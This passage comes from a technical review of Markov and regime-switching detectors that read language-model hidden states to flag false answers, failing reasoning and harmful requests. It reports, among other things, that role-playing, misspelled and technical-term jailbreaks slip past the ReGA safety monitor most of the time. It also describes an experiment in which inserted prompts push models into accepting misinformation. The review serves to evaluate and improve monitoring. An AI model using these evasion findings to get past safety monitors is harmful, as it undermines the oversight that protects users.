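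ReGA also caught an average of 87% of the harmful requests in datasets outside the reference data, so it has not merely memorised AdvBench. However, the dataset on which it did best, catching 93%, probably overlaps with AdvBench. That dataset comes from *Representation Engineering*, which took its harmful instructions from AdvBench. More importantly, each dataset is either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and none contains harmless requests phrased like harmful ones. A detector that only recognised phrasing could therefore pass these tests too.

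The singing question comes closest to such a request because it shares the phrase "without drawing attention" with the disguised harmful request. But it is a single example and shares only that phrase.

A proper test of whether ReGA detects harm or the style of AdvBench would use pairs of harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) uses a version of AdvBench with such pairs, in which a language model made each harmful request harmless by changing as few words as possible. If ReGA detects harm, it should give most of the harmful requests a lower score than their harmless versions. If it detects the style of AdvBench, its AUROC on the pairs should be close to 0.5. ReGA's code is public, so anyone with one of these small models could run the test.

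## Can changes of regime be detected in a model's reasoning?

LUNA, PoLLMgraph and ReGA sort hidden states into groups, then track how a text moves between the groups. Regime-switching models instead keep the hidden states as continuous vectors. They assume that the hidden state changes from one sentence to the next according to one of a few simple rules, called regimes, and that an unobserved Markov chain determines which rule applies. Two teams have fitted such models to step-by-step reasoning. Both found that several regimes predict the next hidden state better than one, but neither measured how well the regimes separate right answers from wrong ones.

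### A switching linear dynamical system

If every law is linear, the model is a switching linear dynamical system. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, use this form:

P(s<sub>t+1</sub> = j | s<sub>t</sub> = i) = T<sub>ij</sub>,

h<sub>t+1</sub> = h<sub>t</sub> + V(M<sub>s</sub>V<sup>T</sup>h<sub>t</sub> + b<sub>s</sub>) + ε<sub>t</sub>, with ε<sub>t</sub> ~ N(0, Σ<sub>s</sub>) and s = s<sub>t</sub>.

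- h<sub>t</sub> is the hidden state at the end of sentence t.
- s<sub>t</sub> is the regime, a latent state numbered from 1 to K, and T<sub>ij</sub> is the probability of going from regime i to regime j.
- V holds the main PCA directions. V<sup>T</sup> compresses a hidden state to k numbers, and V turns k numbers back into a full vector.
- M<sub>s</sub> is a k × k matrix that makes the movement depend on the current position, and b<sub>s</sub> is a constant push.
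- ε<sub>t</sub> is random noise, whose size and shape Σ<sub>s</sub> also depend on the regime.

Suppose the hidden state is a single number. Regime A moves it halfway towards 10 at each sentence, and regime B moves it halfway towards 0. The noise has a standard deviation of 2, and each regime continues with probability 0.9. The last sentence was certainly in regime B, and the hidden state now goes from 5 to 7. The expected value was 7.5 under A and 2.5 under B, so the move is about 12 times as likely under A. But a switch had only a 0.1 chance, so the probability of A is only 0.58. A further move from 7 to 8 raises that probability to 0.94.

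K-means would assign the value 5 to the same abstract state whether the trace was rising or falling. The switching model can separate the two cases because it groups movements rather than positions. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), for example, uses K-means to cluster the reasoning steps, then counts the transitions between clusters.

The fitting procedure resembles Baum–Welch, but it also fits each regime's law by regression, weighting each sentence by the probability that it belongs to that regime. Four regimes require only 16 transition probabilities. Most of the parameters are in the laws. With 40 PCA directions, each law has 1,640 parameters, not counting noise parameters.

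### Four regimes from eight models

Carson and Reisizadeh used eight open models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, DeepSeek-67B and Llama-2-70B. The models reasoned through questions from sets such as GSM8K (school mathematics), StrategyQA (questions that need several facts) and TruthfulQA. The researchers recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence and dropped very small movements. This left about 9,800 traces with 40,000 transitions in total, or about four per trace, so most traces are too short to show a regime that lasts and then gives way to another.

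They first fitted one linear law to all the transitions. Its errors formed several clusters, which suggested that the transitions followed more than one law. They then fitted Gaussian mixtures to these errors and chose four regimes using AIC and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which both penalize extra parameters. They say that the real structure is more complex and that four regimes keep the model manageable.

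The paper suggests that the regimes may correspond to breaking a problem down, exploring, assembling an answer and getting stuck in a failure loop. But the data come from eight models whose hidden states range from 2,048 to 8,192 dimensions, and the paper does not explain how one set of PCA directions can be applied to all of them. If a single fit was used for all eight, some regimes may reflect differences between models or question types rather than stages of reasoning.

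The test was to predict the next hidden state in traces not used for fitting. The measure, R², is the share of variance the predictions explain, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Model | R² |
|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 directions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, no compression | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 directions | 0.58 |
| One linear law fitted to the full vectors | 0.51 |
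| Four regimes with constant pushes only | 0.35 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 0.68 for the full model, so its advantage over a single regime is between 0.10 and 0.16. Constant pushes do badly, which shows that the direction of movement depends heavily on the current position.

It is unclear whether these predictions used only the past. Carson and Reisizadeh say that they inferred each regime from the hidden states so far, but the algorithm they name, forward–backward, normally uses later states too. If it did so here, the movement to be predicted helped to choose the regime, which can make meaningless regimes look useful. For example, if one-dimensional Gaussian noise is split into two regimes, above and below average, knowing the regime explains 64% of the variance. The effect would be much weaker if the noise were spread evenly over 40 directions.

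### Reasoning pushed off course

One experiment comes closer to detecting a failure. Carson and Reisizadeh had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B reason about twelve misinformation themes, such as health myths and conspiracy theories. In some traces they inserted prompts at set points to push the model towards the false claim. There were about 3,000 traces of roughly 50 sentences each. At every sentence they asked the model whether the claim was true and computed a belief score,

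P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

In most traces, the belief score stayed near 0 or jumped to near 1, so the researchers fitted three regimes: rejecting the claim, wavering and accepting it. Misleading prompts made a switch into the accepting regime much more likely. The table compares this three-regime model with a single linear law and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network. Accuracy is the share of traces in which a method correctly predicted whether the final belief score would exceed 0.5.

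| Method | R², Llama | R², Gemma | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear law | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRU | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Three regimes | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The paper's text gives higher accuracies for the simpler methods, up to 0.78. By those figures, the lead could be as small as 0.07.

The regimes may not account for all of the accuracy, because a probe, a separate small neural network, converted the compressed hidden states into belief scores. The paper does not report how well the probe predicts the outcome by itself. It also does not state how many of the 50 sentences each method saw before predicting the last one, so it is unclear how early the methods could give a warning. The result also concerns only models that someone deliberately misled. Carson and Reisizadeh did not test whether their four general regimes predict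 ordinary mistakes, although GSM8K and the other question sets have known answers.

### Do reasoning models have more persistent states?

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses switching models to compare ordinary language models with versions trained further to reason. Of the four pairs compared, three match a Llama or Qwen model with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth matches Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. The models worked on problems from three mathematics sets (GSM8K, MATH-500 and SVAMP) and the multi-subject set MMLU-Pro.

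The traces again have one hidden state per sentence. The researchers compressed these states with CEBRA instead of PCA. CEBRA is a neural network, trained here to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors. They then fitted a switching linear model to these vectors and chose the number of regimes by BIC.

Persistence is the share of sentences that stay in the regime of the sentence before:

persistence = (1/(n − 1)) Σ<sub>t=1</sub><sup>n−1</sup> 1[s<sub>t+1</sub> = s<sub>t</sub>],

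where n is the number of sentences and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The theory in the paper counts regimes as persistent if the probability of staying exceeds 1/K, the value for random switching. At a persistence of 0.8, a regime lasts five sentences on average.

The next table gives averages over the four problem sets. "Regimes in use" gives less weight to regimes that rarely occur. "Distance from random" measures how far the transition probabilities are from equal.

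| Model | Persistence | Regimes in use | Distance from random | Persistence − 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, base | 0.70 | 4.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 0.82 | 4.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, base | 0.78 | 2.60 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 0.79 | 5.30 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B, base | 0.78 | 3.00 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 0.77 | 5.80 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
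| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 0.74 | 5.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.79 | 5.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence clearly rises in only two of the four pairs. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on the distance from random, which rises in all four. But that measure adds almost nothing new. If staying in the same regime is the only transition more likely than 1/K, the distance equals persistence minus 1/K, and the last column shows that the two match to within 0.02 in every case. For the two smaller Qwen models, the distance rises because the reasoning versions use about twice as many regimes, which lowers 1/K.

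The extra regimes could be partly due to longer texts. Reasoning models usually write more, and BIC allows more regimes when there is more data to support them.

Comparing persistence between fits with different numbers of regimes is also risky. Harrasse and colleagues prove that splitting one regime into identical copies can lower persistence without changing how well the model fits. Their fits with exactly five regimes are therefore better evidence. In these, persistence was higher for the reasoning model in all twelve comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.30. (QwQ-32B was not included.)

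By contrast, when researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the number of regimes in use rose within the first quarter of training, but persistence fell. They suggest that longer or more thorough training might be needed.

### Could the regimes be artefacts?

A switching model will return as many regimes as it is asked for, whether or not they exist. Harrasse and colleagues ran several checks:

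- **Correct answers only.** Reasoning models solve more problems, so their regimes might last longer simply because correct reasoning is steadier. On GSM8K problems that both versions solved, the average regime still lasted 4.7 sentences instead of 2.2 for Qwen-1.5B, and 8.7 instead of 2.9 for Qwen-14B.
- **Random training pairs.** CEBRA might create persistence by pulling neighbouring sentences together. The researchers retrained it on pairs of sentences that were not neighbours, and the reasoning model still had the higher persistence in all twelve comparisons.
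- **No prior.** Removing the prior on the transition probabilities changed the number of regimes in use by at most 0.10. The paper describes this prior as favouring persistence, but its formula adds the same count to every transition, like ordinary smoothing, so this check was easy to pass.
- **Shuffled sentences.** Putting each trace's sentences in random order cut the average regime of the Qwen-14B reasoning model on GSM8K from 8.0 sentences to 3.0.
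- **Swapped laws.** Applying the laws to the wrong regimes made predictions much worse. This would probably happen with arbitrary groups too, since the fitting gives each sentence the law that suits it best.

Shuffling is the most informative check because it changes only the order of the hidden states. The switching model's R² was 0.035 to 0.116 higher than that of a single linear law in the original order, but 0.047 to 0.437 lower in random order. The regimes therefore depend on the order of the sentences. The size of the drop is odd, however, because a switching model can match a single law by using the same law in every regime. Such low scores suggest that it overfitted the shuffled traces.

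None of the checks removes the effect of answer length. Short answers from base models limit how long their regimes can last, because a five-sentence solution cannot contain a nine-sentence regime.

Accounting for regime switches also improved the prediction of the next hidden state more for the base model than for the reasoning model in all six settings with published figures, even though reasoning models stay longer in each regime.

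### From predicting activations to detecting failure

A regime can predict hidden states well without helping to find errors. In the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that expressed uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. Knowing that a language model is checking its work helps predict what comes next, but language models check both right and wrong answers. A Markov model could also ignore a direction that holds 1% of the variance and lose at most 0.01 of R², even if errors showed up only in that direction.

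A detector must therefore also connect regimes to outcomes. Harrasse and colleagues do this with a method called PrefixGuard. They give each regime a value based on whether the traces that pass through it end in correct answers, then compute the share of a trace's sentences that fall in regimes with a negative value. PrefixGuard starts four attempts at a problem, stops each one a quarter of the way through its token budget, and continues only the most promising. It then generates some fresh attempts and chooses a final answer.

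The test compared PrefixGuard with self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several attempts, on 444 hard problems that the base models had failed in all eight attempts. PrefixGuard was more accurate in 11 of 12 settings, and its average gain across all 12 was 4.5 percentage points. The settings averaged 37 problems each, so this gain is fewer than two extra correct answers per setting. The largest gain, from 87.5% to 100%, comes from a set of 21 problems on which self-consistency's results varied widely between runs.

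The choice of attempt also depends on a general quality score from CEBRA, the value of the regime transitions and their likelihood. The paper does not test these factors separately or give an AUROC for the share of time in bad regimes, so it is unknown how much the regimes themselves contribute.

In another experiment, Harrasse and colleagues nudged a base model's hidden states towards the transitions of its reasoning version. The base model then solved between 22% and 60% of the hard problems in eight attempts. But they had selected these problems because the base model had previously failed all of them, and it should solve some on a second try anyway. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail eight times in a row 66% of the time, and will still have a 34% chance of solving the problem in another eight attempts. Running the base model again without the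 nudge would have shown how much of the improvement was due to chance.

Other studies find differences between correct and incorrect reasoning but don't test a detector based on them. In *PRISM*, Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had a language model label each step from four reasoning models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) as setup, computation, verification or final answer. After a verification step, correct traces returned to computation 5.9 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. If the rates were 35% and 29%, observing one such return would multiply the odds of a correct answer by only 1.2. The comparison also pools easy and hard problem sets, so part of the difference may reflect difficulty.

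Chang and colleagues also fitted regimes to the hidden states within each step, across the layers of the model. For one model's verification steps on a science test, the average probability of one regime in the last layer was 0.24 higher in incorrect traces than in correct ones. This difference is much larger, but they chose it as an illustration and did not use it to classify new traces.

*How Hard Does It Think?* predicts wrong answers from the number of tokens and a measure called reasoning energy, not from the transitions in its Markov chain. Reasoning energy adds up how much the relationships between a step's tokens change from layer to layer, and it tended to be lower in the final steps of incorrect traces. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) scores traces on features such as early commitment to an answer, frequent switching between seven states and late verification. The switching patterns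 of failed traces differed between models and types of failure, so a detector might need fitting to each.

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, use labels from the start, so they don't have to interpret regimes. They fit one linear law to true texts and another to false ones, and flag a new text if the second law predicts its movement better. The two laws are a continuous counterpart of PoLLMgraph's two Markov chains, except that the vectors come from a separate model that reads the finished text. They report that the method matches or beats methods that need several answers or outside sources. However, for each accuracy measure they chose the alarm threshold that gave the best value, which inflates those results.

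For harmful requests, *SafeDream* (2026) compresses the hidden states of each turn in a conversation into a safety state, predicts how that state will develop, and converts it into a risk score between 0 and 1. Like a switching model, it learns its transitions from data, but it has no separate regimes.

A regime-based detector would also have to provide information that the model's output doesn't. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the information available from the output into one strong detector. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions.

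## Does the order of the states matter?

A Markov model is worth using only if the transitions between abstract states help detection. Otherwise, a detector could just count the states an answer visits. Zhu and colleagues credit PoLLMgraph's results to "temporal information" in the trace, and Wei and colleagues think transitions explain ReGA's lead over a probe.

A simple check is to shuffle an answer's abstract states and score it again. If every order gives the same score, the score depends only on how often each state occurs.

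Shuffling the abstract states is different from shuffling the words. Because of attention, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce different hidden states and perhaps different abstract states. A detector can therefore respond to word order even if it ignores the order of the states.

### LUNA's averages

LUNA's score for false answers is the mean of the state scores, so the order of the states does not affect it. In the three-state example, the trace AACB scores (0.60 + 0.60 + 0 + 0.75) / 4 ≈ 0.49, and so do the eleven other arrangements of the same letters.

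Order can matter only when one abstract state spans two or three tokens. With a span of two, AACB and AABC contain different pairs, and each pair has its own score. But Song and colleagues used longer spans only with grids, and 25 of the 30 settings in their top-five lists for false answers use clusters, so order doesn't affect those 25 detectors.

Song and colleagues also used three metrics to measure how the state scores change along a trace. For false answers, 17 of the 18 correlations between these metrics and AUROC are negative, so error detection was usually slightly worse in settings where the scores changed more over time. This is only weak evidence about whether order could help, because most of the detectors could not use it.

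For unusual and altered inputs, LUNA averages transition probabilities, so the order of the states can change the score. However, a transition can be improbable either because it is a strange move between two common states or because it leads to a state that is rare whatever comes before it. If a state D makes up 1% of normal text regardless of the previous state, every transition into D has a probability of 0.01. A text in which D occurs often will then score low whatever the order of its states.

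The second reason may explain much of LUNA's success with altered inputs, if its fine grids work mainly by putting altered text into rarely visited cells. One could test this by replacing each transition probability P(o<sub>t+1</sub> | o<sub>t</sub>) with the state's overall frequency P(o<sub>t+1</sub>) and measuring how far the best AUROC falls from 0.83.

### PoLLMgraph's hidden Markov score

PoLLMgraph's HMM also does not use the order of the states in a new answer, at least in the formula that Zhu and colleagues give. They simplify P(s<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t−1</sub>, y) to P(s<sub>t</sub> | y), so each latent state no longer depends on the one before it.

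The effect is easiest to see with two tokens and two latent states, X and Y. Let f<sub>t</sub>(s) = P(s | y) P(o<sub>t</sub> | s). The sum over the four possible sequences is

f<sub>1</sub>(X)f<sub>2</sub>(X) + f<sub>1</sub>(X)f<sub>2</sub>(Y) + f<sub>1</sub>(Y)f<sub>2</sub>(X) + f<sub>1</sub>(Y)f<sub>2</sub>(Y) = [f<sub>1</sub>(X) + f<sub>1</sub>(Y)] × [f<sub>2</sub>(X) + f<sub>2</sub>(Y)].

Each bracket involves only one token. The same step works for any number of tokens and latent states, because no factor contains two latent states. The initial latent state s<sub>0</sub> emits nothing, so its probabilities add up to 1 and it drops out of the sum, which becomes a product with one factor per token.

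Let q<sub>y</sub>(a) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s | y) P(a | s) be the factor for abstract state a. If a occurs n<sub>a</sub> times, its factors combine into a single power:

P(y | o<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>n</sub>) ∝ P(y) ∏<sub>a</sub> q<sub>y</sub>(a)<sup>n<sub>a</sub></sup>.

Only the counts remain. This is a naive Bayes classifier, the method behind many early spam filters, with abstract states in place of words.

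The next table shows how the chains and the HMM from the earlier examples score the same four states in two different orders, assuming that true and false answers are equally common.

| Trace | LUNA's mean state score | Plain chain, probability false | HMM, probability false |
|---|---|---|---|
| AACB | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| AABC | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Swapping the last two states reverses the plain chain's verdict and leaves the other two scores unchanged.

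Zhu and colleagues call their simplification a conditional independence assumption and do not discuss what it removes. They could not simply have kept the fitted transitions, because they fit one HMM to true and false answers together, so both share a transition table. If the formula included that table, the label would affect the score only through the initial latent state. Scoring the transitions properly would require a separate table for each label. With 100 latent states, the two tables would contain 20,000 probabilities, far too many to estimate from 82 reference answers.

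### What the transitions still do

Transitions affect how PoLLMgraph learns from the reference answers. Baum–Welch uses them to estimate which latent state corresponds to each token, so they influence the emission probabilities. The Viterbi algorithm also uses them to assign latent states to the reference traces, and those assignments determine P(s | y).

In the earlier example, latent state X emits B more often than Y does, but Viterbi assigns the B in ACBC to Y because both neighbouring tokens belong to Y and latent states tend to persist. If each token were instead assigned to the latent state most likely to emit it, the false answers would have six tokens in X and six in Y, rather than four and eight. The probability that AACB is false would then be 0.70 instead of 0.65. The order of tokens within the reference traces therefore changes the weights, but the order of tokens within the new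 trace still has no effect.

This argument is based on the printed formula and has not been checked against the code that produced the results. The README for Zhu and colleagues' released code describes a demonstration of the plain chain and does not give the HMM's scoring rule. The code may differ from the formula, because the program has to estimate the latent state behind each word of a new answer, probably with Viterbi, to give that word a hallucination score. If it also uses those estimates to score the whole answer, the order of the states would indirectly affect that score.

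### The plain chain does worse

If the code follows the formula, PoLLMgraph's results are evidence against the importance of transitions. The plain chain scores transitions in new answers and the HMM does not, yet the HMM does better on both benchmarks, by at least 0.12 on TruthfulQA. Zhu and colleagues attribute the success of all their versions to state transitions, but that cannot explain the HMM's lead over the plain chain, which they attribute to its extra layer of latent states.

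The transitions may still be informative. The plain chain estimates 125,000 transition probabilities from very little data, so random error may hide a useful signal. A fairer comparison would keep the plain chain's abstract states but replace P(o<sub>t</sub> | o<sub>t−1</sub>, y) with P(o<sub>t</sub> | y), which leaves only 500 probabilities to estimate. If this version scored close to 0.85, a user could get nearly all of PoLLMgraph's performance without fitting a Markov model.

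### ReGA's ablation

The best evidence that transitions help comes from ReGA. Wei and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. These are the average AUROCs over six models:

| Text | State scores alone | Transition scores alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0.920 | 0.865 | 0.975 |
| Conversations | 0.935 | 0.880 | 0.985 |

Adding transitions to the state scores raises the AUROC by 0.055 for requests and 0.050 for conversations. On Mistral, the transition score beats the state score. Wei and colleagues conclude that the combination consistently outperforms either score alone, but for requests to Qwen, the state score alone reaches 1.000 and the combination 0.998.

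The comparison may also be biased towards the combination. Wei and colleagues describe the figures for the separate parts as the "averaged AUROC over the tracked states and transitions". This could mean that they calculated an AUROC for each of the last three states and took the mean, whereas the combined figure is the AUROC of a sum. Adding several noisy scores usually improves detection by itself. If each of the three state scores had an AUROC of 0.92 and normally distributed errors with a correlation of 0.5, their sum would reach about 0.96 without any transitions. With a correlation of 0.9, it would reach only 0.93, so the size of this effect depends on how similar neighbouring tokens are.

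Even if the gain is real, it may not come from the order of the states. By default, ReGA scores two transitions per text and estimates their probabilities from harmless texts alone. The transition score therefore measures how much the last three tokens differ from harmless text. Transitions into a state that rarely occurs in harmless texts will usually have low probabilities. In the request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, both improbable transitions involve states typical of harmful text, with a score of 0.12. Counting how often each state occurs in harmless texts might have flagged the request too.

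In the four worked cases, the state totals also separate harmful requests from harmless ones without the transitions. The two harmful requests have totals of 3.0 and 4.0, and both harmless ones have 4.5, so any threshold between 4.0 and 4.5 works. Wei and colleagues emphasise the low transition probabilities of the request disguised as a simulation game, but its state total is also lower than those of the harmless requests.

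ReGA uses position, since it scores only the last three states in a trace. Shuffling the whole trace would bring states from earlier tokens into those places and could change the score a lot. To test the transitions alone, one would have to shuffle only the last three states, which would leave the sum of the state scores unchanged.

### Experiments that would decide it

The most direct test is to shuffle the abstract states within every reference and test trace, refit the plain chain, and measure how far the AUROC falls. The refitted chain has the same number of parameters as the original, and each state appears as often as before, so any consistent difference between the two chains must come from order. Shuffling only the test traces would only show whether an already fitted detector relies on order.

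Comparing the Markov detector with a bag-of-states classifier would show whether the chain is worth its extra parameters. The classifier represents each text by the number of times it visits each abstract state and learns from these counts which texts are false or harmful. For a fair comparison, both methods should use the same clusters, tokens and labels. If they perform equally well, the bag-of-states classifier is preferable because it is simpler, even if the transitions contain some information.

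Fitting chains with longer memory would test whether the next state depends only on the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* treats this test as one of the checks a fitted Markov chain must pass before anyone relies on it. There is too little data for the test with 250 states, but with eight states a second step of memory adds only 392 parameters. A builder could estimate these from the roughly 2,300 two-step sequences in 82 answers of 30 tokens.

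LUNA's tests of longer spans come close to this experiment. For altered inputs to both Alpaca and Llama2, span is the only possible difference among three of the top five settings. The three for Alpaca score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.76. Song and colleagues do not say which score belongs to which span for either model, so it is unclear whether a longer span helped or hurt.

No one appears to have published the shuffling or bag-of-states test for LUNA, PoLLMgraph or ReGA. Both tests take little extra work because they reuse traces the builder has already recorded.

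### Evidence from other detectors

The closest published experiment is in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), which compares two ways of finding the false tokens in a text. Logistic regression classifies each token separately, while a recurrent network reads the text in both directions. With the same features, the recurrent network's AUROC is 0.11 higher, and the paper attributes 44% of this gap, about 0.05, to token order alone.

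That is a meaningful gain, and a lack of context in the simpler method does not fully explain it, because the features for each token already include running averages and recent changes. The benefit is local, though. One position's influence on another fades after roughly ten tokens, and a small network that looks only at nearby tokens also does well.

The result may not carry over to the Markov detectors. False tokens tend to come in unbroken runs, so a suspicious token is good evidence about the tokens next to it. LUNA and PoLLMgraph classify a whole answer, and the position of the suspicious tokens may matter less for that. The result also comes from features that combine several kinds of signal, rather than from abstract states.

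*TRE* (2026) classifies whole answers and finds little benefit from accounting for when tokens are revealed. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in an answer's tokens over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. Its detector measures the model's uncertainty about newly revealed tokens and gives later steps more weight. On one model, the weighted version scores 83.9, 80.6 and 77.7 on three question sets, compared with 83.2, 79.7 and 77.4 for a plain average.

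Two other studies shuffled hidden states but did not test a detector. When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the states, the difference in persistence between reasoning and base models shrank in all 12 comparisons, but this does not show that order helps separate right answers from wrong ones.

*Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) found that smoother traces went with lower perplexity, a proxy for text quality, with a regression coefficient of −0.96. The paper says that shuffling the states brought the coefficient close to zero and made it statistically insignificant, but its table gives −0.55 and marks it as highly significant. If the table is right, more than half of the association remained after shuffling.

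## Do the abstractions work on new data, tasks and models?

Someone who has built a detector will want to keep using it when people ask about new topics, a new kind of failure appears, or a newer language model replaces the old one. Using it in these cases with the same abstract states, transition probabilities and scores tests transfer. Refitting means collecting labelled examples again and computing new states and scores, so only the method is reused.

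| Test | Language model | Kind of failure | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data | Same | Same | Kept |
| New failure | Same | New | Kept |
| New model | New | Same | Kept |
| Refitting | Any | Any | Fitted again |

Many results that look like transfer come from fitting the abstraction again for each new setting. LUNA builds separate abstractions for each of its ten combinations of task and model, and PoLLMgraph and ReGA need a separate fit for every language model. Successful refits show that a method does not depend on one particular model, but the user still has to do just as much labelling for each fit.

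### False answers on new topics

Zhu and colleagues fitted PoLLMgraph's HMM to TruthfulQA answers from 15 subject categories, such as health, history and politics, and tested it on the other categories. They report an average score over all the test categories and separate scores for six of them, including misquotations and the paranormal.

| Model | Reference data from all categories | Six unseen categories | Average, unseen categories |
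|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13B | 0.85 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.67 |
| Alpaca-13B | 0.85 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.83 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.70 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.88 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.72 |

The average AUROC falls by 0.13 to 0.18. A lack of reference data cannot explain the drop, because the 15 categories contain about 294 answers (36% of the dataset), and 82 answers from the full mix of topics were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.85. The differences between categories mean little because a TruthfulQA category has only about 21 questions on average, which gives an AUROC of 0.7 a standard error of about 0.12.

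A second experiment varied the share of categories in the reference data. The four models scored 0.71 to 0.74 with a quarter of the categories, 0.72 to 0.76 with half, 0.77 to 0.84 with nine-tenths and 0.83 to 0.88 with all of them. Leaving out a tenth of the categories lowered the scores by 0.04 to 0.08. One possible reason is that some TruthfulQA questions are variations on a pattern, such as those asking for a truth that somebody is hiding. A random split can put one variation in the reference data and another in the test data.

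Zhu and colleagues also fitted detectors on one dataset and tested them on the other. Each cell below gives the AUROC for Alpaca-13B, then for Llama2-13B.

| Detector | TruthfulQA, fitted on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA, fitted on HaluEval | HaluEval, fitted on HaluEval | HaluEval, fitted on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | 0.64, 0.64 | 0.63, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.63 | 0.60, 0.61 |
| Latent Activation | 0.61, 0.60 | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.54 |
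| Internal State | 0.64, 0.67 | 0.62, 0.62 | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.62 |
| Plain chain, grid | 0.67, 0.69 | 0.64, 0.67 | 0.66, 0.69 | 0.62, 0.63 |
| Plain chain, Gaussian mixture | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.72, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.66 | 0.64, 0.66 |
| HMM, grid | 0.86, 0.87 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.69, 0.72 |
| HMM, Gaussian mixture | 0.85, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.72 | 0.68, 0.64 |

The HMMs fitted on HaluEval still beat the three probes on TruthfulQA by at least 0.12. But fitting on HaluEval instead of TruthfulQA lowers the HMMs' scores by 0.10 to 0.14, while it lowers those of the plain chain with a Gaussian mixture by only 0.01 or 0.02. The HMMs' lead over that chain therefore shrinks from 0.12–0.15 to 0.03–0.06. Most of this lead depends on having reference answers from TruthfulQA, which suggests that the HMMs' latent states capture features of the dataset as well as signs of falsehood.

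In the other direction, the HMM with a Gaussian mixture drops to 0.64 on Llama2-13B, below the plain chain's 0.66. The HMM with a grid loses less, at most 0.02.

Detectors that don't use Markov models can also generalize poorly. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that the score of a detector based on individual neurons falls from 0.783 within a subject area to 0.563 across areas.

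### Harmful requests from new datasets

Wei and colleagues tested ReGA on eight sets of texts from outside its reference data. The table gives the share of texts it classified correctly, averaged over six language models.

| Texts | Label | Maximal-accuracy threshold | Minimal-false-alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, requests | Harmful | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| JailbreakBench, requests | Harmful | 0.85 | 0.82 |
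| JailbreakBench, conversations | Harmful | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| *Representation Engineering*, harmful set | Harmful | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Average, harmful | | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench, requests | Harmless | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chat 1M, requests | Harmless | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Chat 1M, conversations | Harmless | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| *Representation Engineering*, safe set | Harmless | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Average, harmless | | 0.97 | 0.99 |

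The abstractions transfer fairly well, although these sets contain no harmless requests phrased like harmful ones. Koala is again the exception, with only 53% of the harmful texts caught at one threshold and 47% at the other. Without Koala, the averages would be 94% and 90%.

The thresholds transfer less evenly than one would expect from the averages. At the threshold that maximizes accuracy, ReGA on Qwen catches nearly every harmful text but also flags 19% of the safe set from *Representation Engineering*. On Koala, with the threshold chosen the same way, it flags about 1% of harmless texts and misses almost half of the harmful ones. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, found a similar problem with probes. A threshold set to give 5% false alarms on one collection of harmless prompts gave more on XSTest, whose harmless prompts deliberately contain alarming words. They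 recommend setting thresholds on harmless text from the setting where the detector will be used.

Small false-alarm rates also matter more when harmful requests are rare. If one request in a hundred is harmful, and a detector catches 87% of harmful requests and flags 3% of harmless ones, only 23% of its alarms are correct. At the stricter threshold, 46% are correct.

### Jailbreaks and other kinds of harm

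ReGA's reference data contain openly harmful requests but no jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues tested it on three types of jailbreak and on WildJailbreak, a more varied collection. These are the shares it caught, again averaged over six models:

| Jailbreaks | Maximal-accuracy threshold | Minimal-false-alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Technical terms | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Misspellings | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Role-playing | 0.48 | 0.38 |
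| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.27 |

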